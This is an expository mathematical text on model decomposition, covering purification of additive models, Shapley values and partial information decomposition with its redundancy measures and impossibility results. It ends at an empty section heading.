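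The terms have closed formulas when the inputs are independent, but no closed formula covers dependent inputs in general. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still describes computing the terms as a difficult and open problem. The paper relies on TreeHFD, a 2025 algorithm that estimates them from a data sample using tree ensembles.

### Purification

Many additive models store one table of main effects for each input and one table for each interacting pair, and predict by summing the matching entries. The tables are not unique, because we can add 5 to a row of a pair table and subtract 5 from the matching main effect without changing any prediction. Lengerich and colleagues remove this ambiguity directly by moving everything that a smaller table can hold out of the larger one and into the smaller one, which they call purification.

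For AND of two independent fair bits, start with the whole function in the pair table, with rows for the first bit and columns for the second. Subtract each row's mean and add it to the main effect of the first bit. Then do the same with the columns and the second bit:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&-\tfrac14\\-\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}.$$

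The first bit's term now has the values 0 and 1/2, and the second bit's term has −1/4 and 1/4. Moving the first term's mean of 1/4 into the constant completes the decomposition, which matches the one obtained by averaging. For larger tables, the procedure starts with the highest-order interactions and works downward.

For dependent inputs, the means must be weighted by how often each combination occurs, and centering the columns can make the row means nonzero again. The procedure therefore alternates between rows and columns until all means are zero, and the result satisfies Hooker's conditions. For two fair bits with correlation ρ, each step leaves a fraction |ρ| of the imbalance, so at a correlation of 0.9 the procedure still converges, but each step removes only a tenth of the remaining imbalance. The bound stated by Lengerich and colleagues, under which the imbalance at least halves with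 every step, therefore cannot hold in general.

Purification can considerably change how we interpret a model. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on California house prices, and the unpurified table for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive real estate in the Pacific Ocean, while the purified table did not. The error arose because the unpurified table mixed the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco with the interaction.

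They also reinterpret a study by Wright, Ziegler and König, who simulated interacting gene variants and concluded that random forests are poor at finding interactions. The simulations included an "interaction only" model, x₁x₂, and a "synergistic" model, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. After purification with uniform weights, both have interactions of the same strength, 0.25, but the main effects are 0.5 in the first model and 1.5 in the second. Since the interactions were equally strong throughout, the results support a narrower and more useful conclusion, that the forests were better at finding interactions whose inputs also had strong main effects.

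The analyst still has to choose the weights. Lengerich and colleagues tried uniform weights, the observed frequencies and a mixture of the two. The choice noticeably changed the strength of the main effects in models that imitated COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending. The researchers consider the true data distribution the correct source of weights, but it is rarely known, and rare combinations of inputs make it hard to estimate.

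### Shapley values and additive models

Functional decompositions can be built from baselines, averages or orthogonality conditions, and Bordt and von Luxburg show that every such decomposition corresponds to a value function. They require v(N) to equal the model's output and v(S) to depend only on the values of the features in S. The dividends of any such value function give a functional decomposition of the model. Conversely, any decomposition of the model gives such a value function if we define v(S) as the sum of all terms that use only features in S, and this construction is the inverse of the first.

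Choosing a masking rule is therefore the same as choosing a decomposition. Hooker's terms, for instance, have a value function, although no simple rule for filling in missing inputs defines it. Each decomposition also has its own Shapley values.

The correspondence shows that Shapley values describe a model completely when it is a generalized additive model, which is a sum of curves, one for each feature, with no interactions. With marginal masking, a feature's Shapley value is the height of its curve at the given input, measured from the curve's average, however strongly the features depend on each other. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this on a model of travel data using Kernel SHAP, a common approximation of Shapley values. For the feature they plotted, the values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

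Conditional masking has this property only for independent features. In the linear Gaussian model, the first feature's Shapley value would be

$$\beta_1x_1+\tfrac12\rho\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2),$$

which changes with x₂ although the model's curve for x₁ does not.

If a model contains interactions, a plot of a feature's Shapley values against the feature shows points scattered around a curve, because the Shapley values include shares of interaction terms that depend on the other features. At the highest order, where the scores equal the dividends, the points all lie on one curve, which is the feature's main effect in the functional decomposition.

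Bordt and von Luxburg measure how much interaction a model contains by averaging the number of features per term in the decomposition, weighting each term by its absolute size. On four datasets, additive models without interactions were fairly accurate, although on the more complex datasets some model with interactions was usually slightly better. Nearest-neighbor classifiers, which predict from the most similar training examples, had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the additive models. Their predictions are still easy to explain by showing the examples behind them, so a model with many interaction terms is not necessarily hard to understand.

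## Partial information decomposition: inversion on a larger lattice

When two correlated inputs explain some of the same variance, the overlap lowers the pair's dividend because the subset lattice has no separate element for it. Partial information decomposition (PID), which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that several source variables give about a target variable. It uses a larger lattice that includes elements for such overlap.

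*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the two main kinds of information with a pair of letters. If one letter contains an encrypted message and the other contains instructions for decrypting it, only someone with both letters can learn the message, so the information is synergistic. If both letters contain the same message in plain text, the information is redundant.

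### Three equations for four unknowns

The mutual information between a source X and a target Y is the average amount by which learning X reduces our uncertainty about Y:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. If Y is a fair coin flip and X reveals the result, the mutual information is 1 bit.

Two sources have three mutual informations with the target: I(1;Y) and I(2;Y) for each source alone and I(12;Y) for both together. PID divides these into redundancy (Red), the unique information of each source (Un₁ and Un₂) and synergy (Syn):

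$$\begin{aligned}
I(1;Y)&=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1\\
I(2;Y)&=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_2\\
I(12;Y)&=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1+\text{Un}_2+\text{Syn}.
\end{aligned}$$

The mutual informations alone do not determine the decomposition, because they give only three equations for four unknowns, as Gutknecht, Makkeh and Wibral (2023) point out in *From Babel to Boole*. Two small systems show the problem. In the first, the sources are two independent fair bits and the target is the pair of them. The second uses three independent fair bits, A, B and C. One source contains A and C, the other contains B and C, and the target consists of C and the XOR of A and B, which is 1 when A and B differ. In both systems, each source gives 1 bit about the target and both together give 2 bits. Intuitively, the first system has 1 bit of unique information from each source, while the second has 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit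 of synergy, but the equations allow either decomposition for either system.

The range is narrower if no term may be negative. Solving for the synergy gives

$$\text{Syn}=I(12;Y)-I(1;Y)-I(2;Y)+\text{Red},$$

so the redundancy must be at least I(1;Y) + I(2;Y) − I(12;Y). It also cannot exceed the information of either source. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that these bounds hold for any pair of sources, however many others there are.

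Suppose the values in the earlier example with features A, B and C were bits of information. A and B give 2 bits each and 2 bits together, so their redundancy must be 2 bits. A gives 2 bits, C gives 1, and together they give 6, so their redundancy can be anything from 0 to 1 bit and their synergy anything from 3 to 4. The dividend of A and C is always 3, because it equals their synergy minus their redundancy.

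### The lattice of antichains

With more than two sources, we first need to know which terms exist. Gutknecht and colleagues derive them by classifying each piece of information according to which sets of sources contain it. The empty set contains nothing, the full set contains everything, and every set contains whatever its subsets contain. For two sources, these rules leave four possibilities.

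| In X₁ | In X₂ | In both together | Term | Antichain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Redundancy | {1}{2} |
| Yes | No | Yes | Unique information of X₁ | {1} |
| No | Yes | Yes | Unique information of X₂ | {2} |
| No | No | Yes | Synergy | {12} |

The last column lists the smallest sets that provide the information. None of these sets contains another, so they form an antichain. PID has one term, called an atom, for each antichain. For example, the antichain {1}{23} stands for information that we can get from X₁ alone or from X₂ and X₃ together, but not from X₂ or X₃ alone.

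An antichain α is below an antichain β if every set in β has a subset in α. Information lower in the lattice is easier to obtain, since access to any set in β includes access to some set in α. For two sources, {1}{2} is at the bottom, {1} and {2} are in the middle and {12} is at the top.

Let I∩(α) be the redundancy of α, the information that every set in α provides. It is the sum of the atoms Π at or below α, so we can solve for the atoms from the bottom up:

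$$I_\cap(\alpha)=\sum_{\beta\le\alpha}\Pi(\beta),\qquad \Pi(\alpha)=I_\cap(\alpha)-\sum_{\beta<\alpha}\Pi(\beta).$$

This is the recursion for Harsanyi dividends on a different ordered set. For two sources, both lattices are squares. The synergy is the usual alternating sum, with the redundancy in place of v(none). On the subset lattice, v(none) is always zero because an empty set of sources gives no information.

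For three sources the lattices no longer match. The subset lattice has eight elements, and the lattice of antichains has 18.

| Antichains | Where the information is available |
|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | In every single source |
| {1}{2}, {1}{3}, {2}{3} | In two single sources but not in the third |
| {1}{23}, {2}{13}, {3}{12} | In one source, and in the other two only together |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | In one source, and not in the other two even together |
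| {12}{13}{23} | In every pair but in no single source |
| {12}{13}, {12}{23}, {13}{23} | In two of the pairs |
| {12}, {13}, {23} | In one pair |
| {123} | Only in all three together |

The atom for {1}{23} shows how the inversion works here. Three antichains are below it: {1}{2}, {1}{3} and {1}{2}{3}. Subtracting their atoms gives

$$\Pi(\{1\}\{23\})=I_\cap(\{1\}\{23\})-I_\cap(\{1\}\{2\})-I_\cap(\{1\}\{3\})+I_\cap(\{1\}\{2\}\{3\}).$$

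Mutual information supplies one equation for each non-empty set of sources, which makes seven equations for 18 atoms. The analyst has to supply the remaining 11 values through a redundancy function. Williams and Beer required three properties of this function:

- Symmetry: the order of the sets does not matter.
- Self-redundancy: the redundancy of a single set is its mutual information with the target.
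- Monotonicity: including another set never increases the redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new set contains one that is already there.

Gutknecht and colleagues show that symmetry, self-redundancy and the "unchanged" part of monotonicity follow from what the atoms mean. The "never increases" part is an additional assumption, and some later measures violate it.

Instead of starting from redundancy, we could define the information that at least one of several sets provides, or the information that none of them provides alone, and solve for the atoms from there. Gutknecht and colleagues also tried a stricter notion of synergy, which excludes everything that any smaller group of the sources provides. For three sources, it supplies only four of the 11 missing equations. The choice affects the interpretation, because whatever we don't define directly is a remainder. For example, in a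 PID built from redundancy, synergy is what is left after subtracting everything else.

### Four redundancy measures

Williams and Beer's own measure, I_min, compares the sources separately for each value y of the target. It takes the source that says least about y and averages the result over y:

$$I_{\min}=\sum_y p(y)\,\min_i\sum_{x_i}p(x_i\mid y)\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x_i)}{p(y)}.$$

Minimum mutual information (MMI) averages before taking the minimum, so the redundancy is the smaller of I(1;Y) and I(2;Y). Barrett proposed it for Gaussian variables, and it is popular in applications because it is simple.

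Bertschinger and colleagues start from unique information. They argue from decision theory that it should depend only on how each source relates to the target, not on how the sources relate to each other. They therefore consider every joint distribution Q that preserves the relation of each source to the target. The unique information of X₁ is the least that X₁ adds to X₂ under any such Q, and the redundancy is

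$$\max_Q\bigl[I_Q(1;Y)+I_Q(2;Y)-I_Q(12;Y)\bigr].$$

Griffith and Koch independently proposed the same measure, which is known as BROJA after the initials of Bertschinger and his co-authors. It works only for two sources.

The shared-exclusions measure of Makkeh and colleagues is pointwise, which means that it assigns a value to each individual outcome before averaging. For the outcome x₁, x₂, y it asks how much the statement "X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂" changes the probability of y:

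$$\log_2\frac{P(y\mid x_1\text{ or }x_2)}{P(y)}.$$

Anyone who observes either source knows that this statement is true, so it represents what the two observers have in common.

Three systems are standard tests. In the XOR system, the sources are independent fair bits and the target is their XOR. In the identical-sources system, both sources and the target are the same fair bit. In the two-bit copy, the sources are independent fair bits and the target is the pair. Each entry below gives the redundancy, the unique information of each source and the synergy, in bits.

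| Measure | XOR | Identical sources | Two-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| MMI | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| BROJA | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Shared exclusions | −0.585, 0.585, 0.415 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.415, 0.585, 0.415 |

In the first two systems, the bounds fix the redundancy for any non-negative measure. It is 0 in XOR, where neither source alone provides information about the target, and 1 when the sources are identical. These tests therefore can't distinguish I_min, MMI and BROJA. In the two-bit copy, the bounds allow any redundancy from 0 to 1. I_min gives 1 because each source doubles the probability of the correct target value, from 1/4 to 1/2. BROJA gives 0 because the target determines both sources, so only one Q is possible and the redundancy is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

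Shared exclusions gives XOR a negative redundancy. Take the outcome where both bits are 0. The statement "X₁ = 0 or X₂ = 0" rules out only the case where both are 1. Of the three cases left, only one has an XOR of 0, so the probability of the correct answer falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The shared information is therefore misleading, with a redundancy of log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits. Each source on its own leaves the probability at 1/2, so its unique information must be +0.585 bits to cancel the redundancy. Makkeh and colleagues write the redundancy as an informative part (here 0.415 bits) minus a misinformative part (here 1 bit). Neither part is ever negative.

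I_min and MMI agree on all three tests, but they are different measures. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind door a, b or c. The first source reveals whether it is behind a, and the second whether it is behind c. Each source gives 0.918 bits about the prize's location, and together they give 1.585 bits.

| Measure | Redundancy | Unique, each source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 0.918 | 0 | 0.667 |
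| I_min | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.390 | 0.528 | 0.138 |
| BROJA | 0.252 | 0.667 | 0 |

MMI assigns no unique information because the two sources carry the same amount of information about the target. I_min does assign some, because the sources are most informative about different doors. BROJA assigns no synergy, while MMI assigns two fifths of the total information to synergy. For two Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian target, however, Barrett showed that all three measures give the same decomposition.

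### The dispute over the two-bit copy

Harder and colleagues used the two-bit copy to criticize I_min. In this example, each source gives a different bit of the target, so the sources provide equal amounts of different information. Harder and colleagues proposed the identity property, which says that the redundancy should equal the mutual information between the sources when the target is a copy of both. Ince later proposed a weaker version, independent identity, which requires only that independent sources have no redundancy about a copy of themselves.

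This is a natural requirement if the sources are the past states of two parts of a system and the target is their joint future state. If the two parts never interact, we would expect each part's past to give unique information about its own future.

The case against the identity property starts by renaming the target's four values, 00, 01, 10 and 11, as A, B, C and D. Renaming changes no probabilities, so it should not change any information either (re-encoding invariance). But the target no longer has a first and a second bit. If the true value is A, the first source rules out C and D, and the second rules out B and D. Both rule out D, which raises the probability of A from 1/4 to 1/3. This increase is the 0.415 bits that the shared-exclusions measure gives. Harder and colleagues were right that I_min compares only amounts of information. But the shared-exclusions measure does not compare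 amounts, and it also violates the identity property, so a nonzero redundancy in the two-bit copy is not always the error they identified.

Independent sources can be redundant about other targets even under measures that satisfy the identity property. If the target is the AND of two independent fair bits, the BROJA redundancy is 0.311 bits, which is all the information either source gives about the target alone. Harder and colleagues call this mechanistic redundancy, because it comes from how the target depends on the sources rather than from correlation between them. If we replace the target with the two bits themselves, the BROJA redundancy falls to 0, although the new target determines the AND. Liardi and colleagues recount a proof that such a drop is unavoidable. If redundancy is never negative, satisfies independent identity and never falls when the target becomes more detailed, then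 independent sources cannot be redundant about any function of themselves.

### Nineteen measures

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed measures and check each against about twenty properties. All 19 satisfy symmetry, self-redundancy and re-encoding invariance. BROJA satisfies the most properties (16), and Ince's pointwise measure satisfies the fewest (5). Only I_min, MMI and a measure by Mages and colleagues guarantee non-negative atoms for three or more sources, and all three violate independent identity.

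| Measure | Non-negative atoms | Independent identity | Target chain rule | More than two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MMI | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| BROJA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shared exclusions | No | No | Yes | Yes |

*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) gives a closed formula for two sources that satisfies the paper's long list of axioms, but the list does not require that a duplicate source add nothing. The formula replaces X₁ with a fresh draw from the distribution of X₁ given the target and measures what this draw adds to X₂. Liardi and colleagues point out that it can assign unique information to identical sources. Suppose both sources are the same reading of a fair bit, and the reading is wrong 10% of the time. One source gives 0.531 bits of information, and so do both together. Because the fresh draw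 makes its own errors, the formula gives a redundancy of 0.320 bits, unique information of 0.211 bits for each source and a synergy of −0.211 bits.

Liardi and colleagues also entered the known theorems into an automatic theorem prover to find the largest sets of properties that could all hold at once. If we keep Williams and Beer's three properties, then for two sources we have to drop only the chain rule. For more than two sources, dropping non-negative atoms as well leaves 18 properties, and the alternatives leave 17 or 16. No existing measure satisfies all the properties in any of these sets. Either better measures are possible or the properties have conflicts that nobody has found yet.

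### Two bits of information, three atoms of one bit

The best-known conflict needs three sources. Rauh and colleagues found it in 2014, using two independent fair bits, X₁ and X₂, and their XOR, X₃, as the sources. The target consists of all three bits but has only 2 bits of information, because any two of them determine the third.

Each pair of sources is independent, and the target is a relabeled copy of that pair, so independent identity and re-encoding invariance imply that no two sources have any redundancy. If no atom is negative, every atom below {1} except {1}{23} must then be zero, because it is part of a pairwise redundancy. The 1 bit that X₁ provides about the target must therefore equal the sum of {1} and {1}{23}. Since X₂ and X₃ together determine X₁, {1} is zero and {1}{23} is 1 bit. By the same argument, {2}{13} and {3}{12} are also 1 bit each. These three atoms add up to 3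 bits, but the sources jointly provide only 2 bits about the target.

The following table shows three ways to make the sum correct. The column for zero pairwise redundancy keeps independent identity and allows a negative atom. It also assumes that a source is fully redundant with any pair that determines it, and that the three pairs, each of which determines the target, share all of the target's information.

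| Atoms | Number of atoms | I_min, each | Shared exclusions, each | Zero pairwise redundancy, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {1}{2} and similar | 3 | 0 | 0.415 | 0 |
| {1}{23} and similar | 3 | 0 | 0.170 | 1 |
| {12}{13}{23} | 1 | 1 | 0.245 | −1 |
| Total | | 2 | 2 | 2 |

I_min assigns 1 bit of redundancy to all three sources together, although any two of them are independent. Shared exclusions assigns redundancy to every pair but none to all three together. It avoids negative atoms in this system because it violates independent identity.

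Matthias and colleagues reduced the assumptions of this theorem to non-negative atoms, independent identity and re-encoding invariance, and extended it to three or more sources. Rauh and colleagues had also assumed monotonicity, which is unnecessary, and had used re-encoding invariance without stating it. Lyu and colleagues do not list non-negative atoms among their assumptions, but Liardi and colleagues note that the proof needs this assumption. With two sources, the three properties are compatible, and BROJA satisfies them all.

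### The chain rule

Mutual information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the information about the other part given the first. Many researchers hoped for a redundancy measure with the same property, called the target chain rule. Matthias et al. and Liardi et al. independently proved that this rule conflicts with other basic requirements, even for two sources.

Let X₁ and X₂ again be independent fair bits, let Z be their XOR, and let the target be the pair (X₁, Z). We can apply the chain rule in either order.

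| Order | First step | Second step | Total redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, then Z | About X₁: 0, because X₂ says nothing about it | About Z given X₁: 0, because X₁ is now a constant | 0 |
| Z, then X₁ | About Z: 0, because neither source says anything alone | About X₁ given Z: 1, because each source now determines X₁ | 1 |

Conditioning on Z makes two independent sources perfect predictors of each other, and conditioning on X₁ makes one of them uninformative. Ordinary mutual information avoids this problem because it does not compare sources with each other.

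Matthias and colleagues state the theorem as a conflict between non-negative atoms, the chain rule and re-encoding invariance, but the proof works with much weaker assumptions. It uses re-encoding invariance only to swap the two parts of the target. Two weaker conditions can replace non-negativity: a source that carries no information about the target has no redundancy with any other source, and two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it. Liardi and colleagues instead derive the conflict from the chain rule and Williams and Beer's three properties, and assume from the start that the order of the target's parts does not matter.

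Finn and Lizier had proved an earlier version that also assumed the identity property, and they thought that property caused the problem. However, non-negative atoms and the chain rule together imply the identity property, so dropping it as an assumption would not solve the problem.

| Properties that cannot all hold | Sources | How measures escape |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative atoms, independent identity, re-encoding invariance | 3 or more | I_min and MMI give up independent identity; Ince's measure gives up non-negative atoms; shared exclusions gives up both |
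| Non-negative atoms, chain rule, re-encoding invariance | 2 or more | I_min, MMI and BROJA give up the chain rule; shared exclusions and Finn and Lizier's measure give up non-negative atoms |

Keeping the chain rule leads to counterintuitive redundancy values. Shared exclusions assigns XOR a redundancy of −0.585 bits, although neither source alone carries information about the target. Finn and Lizier's measure gives 1 bit of redundancy when the target is a copy of X₁ and X₂ is an independent fair bit. Both results can be explained in terms of ruled-out outcomes, but they would probably not help someone who wants to know whether two features duplicate each other.

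All 19 measures are invariant under re-encoding. Matthias and colleagues show that a measure can lack this property by applying I_min to one part of the target at a time. This yields 1 bit of unique information from each source for the target (X₁, Z), but 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for (Z, X₁). The decomposition thus depends on the order in which we write the same two bits, which is hard to defend unless the order itself has meaning.

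### Is the lattice to blame?

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, argue that choosing different axioms cannot solve the problem because the labels carry too little information. They construct two systems from hidden bits, each with a three-bit target. In both, the i-th target bit is available from Xᵢ alone or from the other two sources together, so each system has three atoms of 1 bit. In one system the target bits are independent, so the sources give 3 bits about the target. In the other, the third target bit is the XOR of the first two, so the sources give 2 bits. The two systems have the same atoms but different totals, so no formula can recover the total from the atoms.

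The argument depends on how the atoms get their values. Lyu and colleagues look at each target bit separately, find the smallest sets of sources that reveal it and assign the bit to that antichain. In the second system, this counts 3 bits in a target that has only 2. A PID that satisfies the equations for mutual information cannot assign these values, because its atoms add up to the total by definition. The theorem therefore rules out the most intuitive reading of the labels, in which an atom is the amount of information that its sets can recover. It does not rule out every decomposition on the lattice, although Lyu and colleagues suggest that it does.

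### Proposed repairs

In *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) propose one repair, system information decomposition, which changes how the atoms are added when the target consists of the three sources themselves. It keeps the ten antichains that include a single source and requires {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} to have equal atoms. The total is then the sum of all ten atoms minus one of these three. In the XOR case this gives the correct total, 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The rule applies only to three variables, and Lyu and colleagues argue that no way of summing atoms on the lattice works for larger systems in general.

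Kolchinsky gives up the link between redundancy and synergy. He defines redundancy separately from union information, which is the information that at least one source provides, and derives synergy from union information. Independent identity can then hold for any number of sources, but the terms no longer have to add up to the mutual information. Matthias and colleagues object that if redundancy and unique information don't add up to I(1;Y), at least one of them is misnamed, because any information X₁ provides about the target is either available from X₂ or not.

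Chicharro would instead give up re-encoding invariance, so that a target made of two separate bits could be decomposed differently from a single four-valued variable. This suits researchers who care about mechanisms, since different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities up to relabeling. But probabilities alone then no longer determine the decomposition, and the analyst has to justify a particular description of the target.

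Other researchers avoid the full lattice. Ay and colleagues use a different lattice that merges several kinds of redundancy, which removes the conflict between non-negative atoms and the identity property but makes the result less detailed. Lyu and colleagues define unique information and synergy for many sources directly, without trying to define the remaining atoms. Some measures use ordinary mutual information alone and show only whether redundancy or synergy is larger.

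Until there is a better solution, the choice of measure has to depend on the question. Liardi and colleagues recommend non-negative atoms if the atoms should represent amounts of information that someone could transmit or use, and independent identity if the sources are past states of separate parts of a system. For small or noisy samples, they recommend a continuous measure, whose values change only slightly when the estimated probabilities do. I_min, MMI, BROJA and shared exclusions are continuous, but Ince's and Kolchinsky's measures are not.

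### Several targets

Integrated information decomposition, developed by Mediano and colleagues, extends PID to several targets. A typical application takes the present states of two parts of a system as sources and their future states as targets. Each atom has one antichain for the sources and one for the targets, so two sources and two targets give 4 × 4 = 16 atoms. For example, the atom from {12} to {1}{2} is information that the two present states contain only jointly but that each future state contains separately. Möbius inversion works as before on the product of the two lattices, but it requires a double-redundancy function, which measures the information common to several sources that is also common to several targets. The analyst must choose this function too, because mutual information does not determine it.

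## Why one signed score cannot separate redundancy from synergy

PID requires the analyst to choose a redundancy measure, and different measures give different results. A dividend requires no such choice because the value function determines it completely. Analysts often read a positive pair score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. If v measures information, the sign shows which of the two is larger, but the score doesn't show how much of each there is.

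### Synergy minus redundancy

Let v(S) be the information that the sources in S give about a target Y. The dividend of a pair is then I(12;Y) − I(1;Y) − I(2;Y), and by the PID equations this equals

$$m(12)=\text{Syn}-\text{Red}.$$

The unique information cancels, and the redundancy remains with a minus sign because both single sources include it. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, trace this relation to Williams and Beer and note that it holds for every PID with two sources. The dividend with its sign reversed is called the co-information.

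With three sources, the sign of the full set's dividend no longer has this meaning. Expressing the seven mutual informations through the 18 atoms gives

$$\begin{aligned}
m(123)={}&\Pi(\{123\})+\Pi(\{1\}\{2\}\{3\})-2\,\Pi(\{12\}\{13\}\{23\})\\
&-\sum_i\Pi(\{i\}\{jk\})-\sum_i\Pi(\{ij\}\{ik\}),
\end{aligned}$$

where j and k are the two sources other than i. The synergy of all three sources and the redundancy of all three both have a plus sign. If the sources are three copies of one fair bit and the target is that bit, the dividend is 1 − 3 + 3 = 1. If the target is the XOR of three independent bits, the dividend is also 1. The dividends of the pairs still distinguish these cases, since they are −1 for the copies and 0 for the XOR. With only two sources there are no smaller groups to check.

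### Two systems with the same information values

The two systems used to introduce the PID equations have the same dividend, although their sources provide information about the target in different ways. In the copy system, each source provides its own bit of the target. In the shared-bit system, the target consists of a bit C that both sources contain and the XOR of their private bits. In both systems, v is 1 for each source and 2 for the pair, so the dividend is 0. Any Shapley interaction index computed from these values is also the same for both.

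Whether a PID can distinguish the two systems depends on its redundancy measure. In each system, redundancy equals synergy because their difference is zero, so the table gives only one number per system.

| Measure | Copy system | Shared-bit system | Distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Dependency constraints (James and colleagues) | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Ince's pointwise measure | 0 | 1 | Yes |
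| Pairwise reference (Van Santen and colleagues) | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| I_min | 1 | 1 | No |
| MMI | 1 | 1 | No |
| Finn and Lizier's measure | 1 | 1 | No |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.415 | No |
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0 | No |

BROJA distinguishes the two systems by comparing joint distributions that preserve each source's relation to the target. In the shared-bit system, a private bit alone gives no information about the XOR, so we can replace both private bits with random bits unrelated to the target without changing what either source reveals. The sources together then provide only C, so the redundancy is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The copy system allows no such replacement.

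Shared exclusions fails because, in both systems, learning that at least one source has its observed value raises the probability of the correct target value from 1/4 to 1/3.

Van Santen and colleagues propose the pairwise-reference PID, which compares the data with the most random distribution that has the same relation between every two of the three variables. Let C⁽²⁾ be the co-information of that reference distribution, and let I⁽³⁾ be the difference between its entropy and that of the data. Then

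$$m(12)=I^{(3)}-C^{(2)}.$$

I⁽³⁾ and C⁽²⁾ are both 0 for the copy system and both 1 for the shared-bit system. The measure counts I⁽³⁾ as synergy. It counts C⁽²⁾ as redundancy if positive, and adds its absolute value to the synergy if negative. An advantage is that a standard likelihood-ratio test can check whether I⁽³⁾ is greater than zero. In simulations with 2,000 observations, the test detected the interaction in every sample when I⁽³⁾ was about 0.01 bits or more.

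However, I⁽³⁾ is not a general measure of interaction. It is zero for the AND of two independent fair bits, because the pairwise relations already determine the joint distribution. If noise flips the output 10% of the time, I⁽³⁾ rises to 0.077 bits, and it returns to zero as the noise disappears. When the target is binary and every combination of source and target values has nonzero probability, I⁽³⁾ is zero exactly when the two sources' effects on the log-odds are additive.

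### Two systems with the same explained variance

The problem also arises when v measures explained variance. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, use the target

$$Y=X_1+X_2+cX_1X_2,$$

where X₁ and X₂ are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. One version has c = 0 and uncorrelated features. The other has c = √6 and a correlation of 0.5.

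| Setting | Explained by X₁ | Explained by X₂ | Explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0, correlation 0 | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) | 2 (100%) |
| c = √6, correlation 0.5 | 5.25 (50%) | 5.25 (50%) | 10.5 (100%) |

Each subset of features explains the same share of the total variance in both settings, and the pair's dividend is zero in both. In the second setting, the best prediction from X₁ alone is 1.5X₁ plus a multiple of X₁², because X₁ also helps predict X₂ and their product. This overlap between the two features lowers the dividend by exactly as much as the interaction raises it.

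To separate the two effects, König and colleagues fit the best additive approximation g₁(X₁) + g₂(X₂) to the target. Let h be the difference between the best unrestricted prediction and this additive model. Neither feature alone can predict any of h, so h is a pure interaction, and for two features it is the same pair term that Hooker's conditions give. The dividend of explained variance then becomes

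$$m(12)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(h)}_{\text{interaction}}-\underbrace{\Bigl[\mathrm{Var}\,\mathbb E(g_1\mid X_2)+\mathrm{Var}\,\mathbb E(g_2\mid X_1)\Bigr]}_{\text{cross-predictability}}-\underbrace{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1,g_2)}_{\text{covariance}}.$$

Cross-predictability measures how well each feature predicts the other's main effect. The covariance term measures whether the two main effects tend to push the target in the same direction. In the correlated system, the interaction is 2.70 (26% of the total variance), the cross-predictability is 0.74 (7%) and the covariance term is 1.96 (19%). Subtracting the last two from the interaction gives 2.70 − 0.74 − 1.96 = 0. In the uncorrelated system, all three terms are zero.

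Computing the interaction part requires one number beyond v, the variance that the best additive model explains. Here the best additive model explains 7.8 and the unrestricted model explains 10.5, so the interaction part is 2.7. A value function does not contain the additive model's explained variance because it records only how well an unrestricted model can do with each subset. In practice, the full decomposition takes three additional model fits for any two groups of features, regardless of their size.

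Knowing how strongly the features correlate would not be enough to separate redundancy from synergy. König and colleagues construct three systems in which the two features have the same joint distribution, with a correlation of 0.5. In each system, one feature alone explains 70% of the variance, the other alone explains 30%, and together they explain 100%. By their formulas, pure interaction accounts for none of the variance in one system, about 10% in another and about 27% in the third. Strongly correlated features can also have separate effects. Suppose two numbers from 0 to 99 share their tens digit but have independent units digits, and the target is the sum of the units digits. The numbers are highly correlated, but neither reveals anything about the other's contribution to the target.

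Dependence can make the dividend positive even without any interaction. In another of their examples, homework adds 4 points to a student's exam score and a review session adds 2, but students who do their homework tend to skip the session. Homework alone explains 2.25 of the variance in scores, the session alone explains 0, and both together explain 3, so the dividend is +0.75. Attendance seems useless until we know who did the homework, because the 2 points attendees gain from the session cancel the points they lose on average by doing less homework.

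König and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on wine quality. Residual sugar and density are positively correlated but have opposite effects on quality, so each becomes much more useful when the other is known. Citric acidity was one of the best single predictors, but removing it from the full model barely reduced its performance. An importance score based only on removal would have made citric acidity look irrelevant.

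### Substitutes and duplicates

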